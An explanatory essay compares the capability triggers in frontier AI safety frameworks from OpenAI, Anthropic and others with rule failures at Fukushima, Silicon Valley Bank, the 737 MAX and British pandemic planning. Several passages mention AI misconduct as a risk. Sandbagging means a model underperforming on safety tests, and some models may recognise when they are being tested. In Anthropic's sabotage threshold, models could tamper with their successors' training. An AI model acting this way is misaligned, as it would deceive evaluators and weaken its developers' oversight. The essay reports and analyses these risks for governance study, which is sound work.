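# Scenarios that would void the triggers in frontier AI safety frameworks

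## What do frontier safety frameworks promise, and what sets their safeguards off?

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models names the catastrophic risks it watches for, explains how it tests for them, and commits to some response if a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, though laws in California and the European Union now call on the largest developers to publish something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets its threshold for harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

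Nearly every framework centres on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. X is usually an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Y may be further testing, tighter security around the model, filters on its answers, a public report or a halt.

This form spread quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also recommended that the whole industry fix risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. Ahead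 of the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) presented that framework as progress on voluntary commitments from the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. By then the policies had enough in common for METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to catalogue their shared parts, which include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

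The conditional form is appealing because people who disagree by decades about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do once a model can walk a novice through making a pathogen. It also spares developers the expense of safeguards until there is evidence that they are needed. But this is a good arrangement only if the evidence arrives before the harm.

For a simple example of how such a rule can fail, suppose a sick child's parents agree to call the doctor if her temperature passes 39 degrees. The temperature is the index, the quantity or event they watch. Passing 39 is the trigger, the condition that obliges them to act. The rule rests on a premise, something that must be true for the trigger to fire when it should. Here, the premise is that the fever climbs as the illness gets worse. Then a grandparent gives the child paracetamol, which lowers a fever without curing an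 infection. The thermometer reads 38, so nobody calls the doctor. This is a premise-breaking scenario, a plausible development that makes a premise false while everyone follows the rule.

A voided trigger differs from a breach because an auditor could not find it by comparing a company's conduct with its rules. A late test is a breach, and an auditor can find it by comparing two dates. For example, Anthropic (2026) records on its policy's update page that in 2024 the company finished one round of tests three days after its own deadline, a lapse it judged to pose minimal risk.

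### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each, the framework describes two capability thresholds, the levels at which it calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's High level covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A model at this level needs security controls during development and effective safeguards before release. The Critical level covers abilities that create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A model at this level needs effective safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

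In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through laboratory equipment without human involvement. In cybersecurity, High means removing the bottlenecks that keep attacks small, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical means finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out a novel attack given only a general goal. In self-improvement, High means having the same effect, relative to 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means either a superhuman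 research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable, there must be a plausible causal path to harm, and the harm must be severe, new relative to the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Dangers that fall short go into "Research Categories", which OpenAI promises to study further and for which it lists only potential responses. One of these is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently on a safety test than it would in real use. This placement is awkward because a model that sandbags can spoil the measurements OpenAI relies on to track the three abilities on the list.

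*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the biological threshold for leaving open whether the model must be able to help one novice in ten thousand or all of them. It also objects that safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no stated level of assurance. The first version of the framework also had Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI dropped. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that these levels triggered little but describes their removal as a loss, because they helped observers track how close a model was to becoming dangerous.

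All this leaves much to the company's judgement, which OpenAI used cautiously in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the first at that level.

Under the framework, the trigger required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company paused the Astra activities that fell short of new security requirements and continued the rest under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*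 (2026), a separate security incident contributed to that slowdown. OpenAI decides whether the new controls count as the missing Critical standard, and therefore whether these steps amount to the halt the framework requires.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and announces a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, groups safeguards by stage, from research to internal deployment to external deployment. OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten safety framework by early December 2026, so High and Critical remain the working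 definitions.

OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law. This framework starts from a much lower threshold of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and sorts models into three tiers. Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Other tiers cover loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not track as a separate category.

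### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's policy, at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026, is structured differently. For each of four thresholds, a table lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt as a company and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

Two thresholds concern weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to create a novel weapon. Another threshold applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter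 first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors.

Anthropic would consider the last threshold, automated research, met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times more computing power and 3 times better algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A doubled pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. The doubling condition would be met much earlier than OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which requires a fivefold acceleration over 2024.

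Until February 2026, Anthropic undertook not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current text, citing competition between developers, separates plans from recommendations, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The goals in its published safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". Its firm undertakings are mostly procedural. It will publish a risk report covering all its models every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It will obtain outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. It also has a duty to delay development, but only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

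The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. The company says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is candid, and revising a definition that has stopped making sense is probably better than keeping it. But an outsider who wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold must first check which definition applied at the time.

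### The frameworks side by side

Three other large developers have comparable documents, described here in their 2025 editions; details may have changed since. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching them. Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from specific catastrophic scenarios and assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. xAI's Risk Management Framework is the most quantitative of the group.

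| Framework and edition | Index watched | Risks covered | What the trigger obliges | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 (July 2026) | Company's judgement, informed by tests, of ability and use; for research, also the pace of progress | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Planned safeguards at each threshold; analysis in risk reports; outside review in some cases | Reporting and governance are commitments; roadmap goals and industry-wide standards are not |
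| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025), High level | Test results and expert judgement | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Security controls for all three; misuse safeguards before release for biology, chemistry and cyber; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, for cyber | Mandatory wording, but no stated level of assurance |
| The same, Critical level | As above | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Mandatory wording, but OpenAI writes the standard |
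| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers, from tests and other evidence | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; manipulation (exploratory) | No deployment while remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Serves as OpenAI's framework under Californian and EU rules |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Early-warning tests for critical capability levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment (exploratory) | A response plan; a reviewed safety case before general release | Security levels are recommendations |
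| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Contribution of a model to defined threat scenarios | Cyber; chemical and biological | No release at the high level; a stop to development at the critical level | Plain wording, but Meta judges whether a model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Benchmark scores | Malicious use; loss of control | Before deployment, fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | Numerical, with numbers that xAI chooses |

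The criterion in the xAI row is how the finished system responds to dangerous requests, whereas the other companies mostly assess what a model could do with its safeguards removed. A model trained to refuse such requests reliably would satisfy xAI's criterion even if it had extensive knowledge of pathogens.

The frameworks also cover different risks. OpenAI made its first Critical designation because of cyber ability, which has no row in Anthropic's table. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework publishes no level of cyber ability that would require the company to take a specific action. Anthropic can still address hacking through its separate usage policy and its risk reports, which may cover dangers beyond the four in the table. Anthropic also has a threshold for sabotage by misaligned models, and a model's ability to break out of its confinement would be relevant to it. OpenAI's Preparedness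 Framework instead makes misalignment safeguards depend mainly on a model's hacking ability.

### Five premises

Despite these differences, the frameworks make much the same five assumptions about how danger arises. Any of them could turn out to be false even if no one breaks a rule.

1. The index moves with the danger. OpenAI describes its routine tests as proxies for risk, and a proxy is useful only while the score and the danger rise together. Training compute, the computing power that goes into building a model, is a cruder proxy. It helps to determine which models fall under OpenAI's legal framework, and an earlier Anthropic edition used it to schedule tests. If a model became dangerous in a way that neither compute nor the chosen tests picked up, the index would stay where it was.

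2. Someone can read the index in time. This depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability. The critic of its framework replies that a safety test has to supply an upper bound, which calls for a margin on top of the score, and that OpenAI mentions none. Anthropic once specified a sixfold margin and removed it in 2024, because the science of testing could not support confident predictions. Among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

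3. The index covers every place where harm can arise. Early commitments concentrated on release to the public. Current ones reach further, but unevenly. Under OpenAI's framework, internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it) calls for misalignment safeguards at the High level for cyber ability, while High self-improvement ability brings only security controls. Anthropic's risk reports cover an unreleased model if the company determines that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already reported. A model can therefore be in daily use among staff and still fall outside the next report.

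4. Danger sits in one model and grows more slowly than reviews come round. Companies mostly test model by model, and Anthropic's main reports may come six months apart. In November 2026 the two halves of this premise came under strain together. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet it. Both statements can be true. To its credit, the word "expect" in Anthropic's definition let the trigger fire ahead of the evidence from any existing model. But a threshold that a company can cross while none of its models has done so sits oddly with safeguards that attach to models. Anthropic seems to have noticed: EconoTimes' *Anthropic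 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it intends to write a separate policy on the speed of research.

5. The company is free and willing to act. A trigger is an instruction to people who may have reasons to ignore it or may lack the power to follow it. At OpenAI an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. OpenAI's framework also has a clause on marginal risk, the risk one company's model adds to what rivals' models already pose, under which it may relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without them. Willingness can run ahead of obligation too. On 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause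 in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 permits such a pause at any time but demands one only in those few competitive situations, which leaves most of the weight on the judgement of whoever runs the company.

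## How have other industries' risk plans failed while their rules were being followed?

AI safety frameworks date only from 2023, so there are few examples of a trigger failing because an assumption behind it proved false. Governments, banks, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have much longer experience with similar rules, which set in advance what to measure and how much protection each reading calls for. In four disasters since 2011, the people in charge largely followed such rules, and official inquiries with access to internal documents later investigated why that had not been enough.

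Each case has a different main fault. British pandemic planners prepared for the wrong scenario. American bank supervisors relied on the wrong index. Boeing relied on an outdated assessment of a flight-control system, and the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant did not act on a warning from its own engineers. The faults overlap, and some kind of warning preceded all four disasters.

### Britain and the wrong scenario

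Before Covid-19, British officials regularly assessed the emergencies the country might face. For each type they wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of events, and departments planned against it. The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained two such scenarios for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic in which half the population fell ill and at least 750,000 people died. The other was a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which in the 2019 scenario made 2,000 people ill and killed 200.

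British planners assumed that any disease capable of causing a pandemic would behave like influenza. They expected contact tracing to keep outbreaks of a new disease small, even if the disease was severe. Covid-19 was caused by a coronavirus, like SARS, but it spread as widely as influenza, and Britain had no plan for that combination. The inquiry counted more than 235,000 deaths, according to "Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning" in *Civil Service World*.

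Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, did not underestimate the possible death toll. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that would be 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025), over three times the toll of Covid-19, although the planners' figure leaves out any measures to slow the disease.

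Britain's planners thought it almost certainly impossible to contain a new influenza virus, so they prepared mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. The country could trace the contacts of a few hundred patients with a rare disease, but it had no system for mass testing, tracing or isolation. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers dropped the influenza strategy and improvised a lockdown.

In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic threat, and that experts across the Western world said so. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her team lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. She said the system relied on building general capabilities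 and adapting them to events.

This is a reasonable defence of not planning for everything, but planners could have reached the missing scenario just by taking the SARS entry already on file and asking what would happen if contact tracing failed. People also tend to read a short list of scenarios as permission to ignore whatever is not on it. Hallett found that the two entries had this effect, because they signalled that nobody needed to prepare separately for a non-influenza pandemic. People could easily read the short lists of tracked risks in AI frameworks the same way.

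Officials had chances to notice the problem. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its 2015 outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of twelve actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and completed neither of these two.

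Eight months later, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. But Cygnus covered only influenza and gave participants no chance to practise stopping the virus early. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

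According to successive risk assessments, the health department had a national plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for it, received no UK-wide plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Britain's 2011 strategy was for the wrong disease, and it went more than eight years without an update.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the wrong index

American supervisors watch large banks more closely than small ones, sorting them mainly by total assets. Until 2018, tougher federal standards began at $50 billion. Congress then raised the threshold, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted fairly light standards for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, with heavier ones above that. The premise is that the danger a bank poses rises with its size, and rises slowly enough for supervisors to keep up.

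Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. The rules defined a bank's size as its average assets over four quarters, which lags behind its actual size when it is growing fast. A bank that reported assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $105 billion and $130 billion in successive quarters would average $97.5 billion, so it would still count as below the $100 billion threshold when its assets were already 30 per cent above it. Transition periods added more delay. Silicon Valley Bank's first Federal Reserve stress test, a simulation of how it would fare in a severe downturn, was due in 2024, but the bank failed in March 2023.

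Measuring the bank's size faster would have helped only a little, because the danger came from its bonds. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds when interest rates were very low. When rates rise, old bonds lose value because buyers can get a better return on new ones. Bonds like these lose roughly 6 per cent of their value for each percentage point rise in long-term rates, so a 2.5-point rise takes off about 15 per cent. By the end of 2022 the bank had some $91 billion in bonds that it intended to hold to maturity, and they were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, a loss nearly as large as its entire equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital ratios, so the ratios, which supervisors also watched, barely moved.

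A bank can survive such losses if its depositors don't withdraw their money. But about 94 per cent of this bank's deposits were uninsured, and many of its customers knew one another. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. The bank's total assets, which determined its level of supervision, had hardly changed in a year.

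In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors. It found that the supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had done too little about the weaknesses they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve also criticised the 2019 changes. The public broadcaster KQED reported that these changes exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny and came with a shift towards less assertive supervision.

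American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, a commentary from a centre-right think tank, disputes this last point, arguing that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises instead of the looser rules. Both explanations can be true, because rates rose and a rule based on size gave supervisors no automatic reason to respond. But the objection weakens the case that stricter application of the old approach would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's severe stress scenario for 2022 assumed a recession with short-term interest rates near zero, so it would not have tested Silicon Valley Bank against the rising rates that caused its problem.

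Asset size and training compute appeal to rule-makers because each is a single number that outsiders can check and that is hard to dispute.

### The 737 MAX and the stale assessment

Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an older airliner. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted on readings from only one sensor, even though the plane had two.

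Under US certification practice, a manufacturer rates the severity of each possible malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might make the plane harder to control or give the crew more work. Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it without exceptional skill. It drew that assumption from official guidance and used it for all its models.

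MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing did reassess the hazard rating after the 2016 change, according to a footnote in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board. Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator and concluded that the rating should stay the same. The tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but none of the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time, so they were a poor check on how quickly a confused crew would respond.

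The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as MCAS evolved, and that nobody had adequately reviewed the design assumptions. Boeing had renewed the hazard rating without re-examining the reasoning behind it. This is harder to spot than a missed review because the file contains a recent date and a signature.

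In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes while the crew tried to keep it up. Meanwhile, the control column shook and the airspeed and altitude displays showed conflicting readings. In March 2019, a similar failure caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

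Boeing had evidence against its premise six years before the first crash. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing cited this result in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. It never told the FAA about the result, and no specific requirement obliged it to. Boeing also had a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

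An FAA review after the first crash, which was never finalized, identified no instance of noncompliance. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, concluded that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules themselves must be at fault. But Boeing was also not fully open with the FAA. In 2013, its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The 737 MAX is therefore an imperfect example of a voided trigger. The premise about pilots failed, but concealment made the failure harder for anyone outside Boeing to catch.

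AI developers face the same temptation to keep using an old risk rating. After testing a model to establish its risk level, a company can give it new tools or let it work longer on each task. Repeating the tests would help only if they reflected those changes.

### Fukushima and the unheeded warning

A nuclear plant on the coast has to withstand the largest tsunami its designers expect. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, it designed for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height of the tsunami that reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. It cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres above sea level and put the first four reactors there. TEPCO later raised the design figure to 5.7 metres, and in 2009 to 6.1. It assumed that the coast's known history was a good guide to the largest tsunami that could occur there.

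New research raised the estimated tsunami risk at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2002 a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the plant's coast, including stretches with no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, well above the ground on which the reactors stood. TEPCO's management asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, and built no new defences while it waited. The company reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

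Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached about 15 metres above sea level around the first four reactors. The water knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The chairman of NAIIC, the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen.

The Onagawa plant, further up the coast and closer to the earthquake, survived. Its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, first estimated a tsunami height of about 3 metres, much like TEPCO's estimate. But its planners also considered much older tsunamis, including one in the year 869, and put the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and the wave reached about 13 metres, leaving a margin of about 0.8 metres. The plant had some flooding and lost most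 of its outside power lines, but its reactors shut down safely.

Onagawa's operator did better under the same national rules by leaving a wide margin for error, although its initial forecast was no better. Only 80 centimetres of that margin remained when the wave came, and a slightly higher wave might have made Onagawa a second failure, so the plant's survival should not be treated as a triumph of foresight.

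TEPCO's estimate was unusually precise for a warning and came from inside the company, but it led to nothing because the company could treat it as provisional while experts were studying it. Something similar happened in the other cases. Exercise Alice produced actions that nobody was assigned to carry out, the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank recorded problems faster than they forced the bank to fix them, and Boeing's simulator result was in a document that its regulator did not see. All these organisations had rules for what to do when a measure crossed a threshold, but much weaker rules, or none, for what to do when somebody found evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place.

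AI companies are better than this at publishing their doubts, as Anthropic does about its own tests. But publishing a doubt adds little unless someone has to act on it by a set date.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The older industries had far more experience to learn from. Aviation regulators had investigated crashes for decades, and Boeing could measure how long pilots took to respond to a fault. Japan had written records of tsunamis covering more than a thousand years. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-enabled catastrophes, so the premises of AI frameworks rest largely on argument, tests of current models and a few incidents. This gives some reason to expect those premises to be less reliable than Boeing's. It also means that we cannot estimate how often they will fail from four cases in other industries.

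Those industries also had powerful outside regulators. The FAA could refuse to certify a plane or ground a fleet, and the Federal Reserve could order a bank to change course. The contrast with AI is less sharp than it looks, because by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. But even a deferential regulator gives the public somebody to complain to and sets rules that the company cannot rewrite on its own, whereas AI companies can rewrite their frameworks.

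Hindsight is a more awkward problem. Inquiries investigate disasters, so they find the warnings that came true. They rarely count the alarming estimates that came to nothing or the rough indexes that worked well enough for years. In 2008, TEPCO's figure of 15.7 metres was one calculation based on a disputed theory, though it looks damning now beside a flood of about 15 metres. Japanese judges have disagreed about how much weight it deserved. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to act. In 2025 an appeal court overturned the order, finding that they had not had enough reason to expect such a wave.

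The Covid inquiry heard competing views of which lesson to draw, much like the argument over the Federal Reserve's review. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told Hallett that planning for influenza was a much smaller mistake than assuming nobody could stop the disease from spreading. If he is right, a longer list of scenarios would not have helped much, because planners would have made the same assumption in each. Hallett blames both mistakes. Hancock is not a neutral witness, since he was in charge of the strategy for the eighteen months before the pandemic, but I still think adding scenarios does little good if they all share a bad assumption.

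AI is also harder to plan for than a natural hazard such as a tsunami, because AI developers, like banks, respond to the rules that govern them. They may favour methods that keep them below a threshold even if they have no intention of evading it. A mistaken premise about earthquakes may have been wrong all along, but a premise about AI can be right when a company adopts it and become wrong partly as a result.

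## When does training compute stop showing how dangerous a model is?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while building a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so a rule based on compute can take effect before there is a model to test.

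Compute also used to be a good guide to ability. Around 2020, researchers found that language models' errors in predicting text fell smoothly as compute grew, a pattern known as a scaling law. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) attributes regulators' interest in compute partly to this pattern and partly to the chips themselves, which are scarce and fairly easy to track. But Caputo worried that governments were writing rules as if better AI came from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By then, companies were getting much of their improvement in other ways.

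### Anthropic's fourfold rule

A count of operations misses improvements in method. Effective compute is an attempt to include them:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a company trains a model with twice as many operations as its last one, and its new methods make each operation twice as effective, effective compute has quadrupled.

Anthropic's original policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of accumulated post-training improvements, meaning gains from work done on a model after pretraining. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. OpenAI's first framework aimed for a test at every doubling of effective compute. SaferAI's *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's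 Preparedness Framework* preferred this shorter interval, noting that an important ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing only after each fourfold increase could miss most of a change like that.

If compute and efficiency each tripled every year, as in the example Anthropic now uses to define a normal pace of progress, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. It would quadruple, triggering the fourfold rule, every log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The number of operations alone would take 15 months to quadruple. Including efficiency halves the wait but makes the rule harder for outsiders to verify, because they can estimate how many chips a company ran and for how long, but have little way of checking how much its methods have improved.

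Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced both halves of the schedule with regular risk reports and extra analyses for significantly more capable releases. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. The policy now uses effective compute only to measure the overall pace of progress. OpenAI's High and Critical levels don't depend on compute either. METR surveyed twelve company policies and found that most compare test results with described levels of ability.

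A model that becomes dangerous without much extra compute would therefore no longer avoid the main triggers at these companies for that reason alone. But Anthropic's 30-day period starts only when somebody there concludes that a model's risks have risen, whereas the old rule applied even if nobody suspected a problem. If nobody notices a jump in ability, it won't be covered until the next scheduled report.

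### The lines in law

Legislators still rely on compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The 400-billion-parameter model above would fall under the strictest European rules but outside the Californian ones. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) acknowledged that thresholds were already central to such rules, although it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

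These thresholds determine which models fall under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers those that meet the Californian or European definition. OpenAI says that its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach in a May 2026 announcement, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". The difference matters most for loss of control and manipulation, because only the Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for them. OpenAI would still have to consider a small but capable model under the Preparedness Framework's three categories. But if the model fell below both legal thresholds and European regulators did not single it out, neither framework would require OpenAI to assign it a loss-of-control risk tier.

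### How models improve below the line

The simplest way to make a model more capable without more training compute is to use more compute when it runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the most common answer. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of abstract puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model solved 75.7 per cent of them, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much inference compute. Its training was the same in both cases, so the extra compute did not move it closer to any legal threshold based on training compute.

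Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a less complete way around compute thresholds, because California and the EU both count the operations it uses towards a model's total. But a modest addition to that total can make a model much more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares several models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to the table of Kaplan's figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a composite index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between those two scores to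 reinforcement learning.

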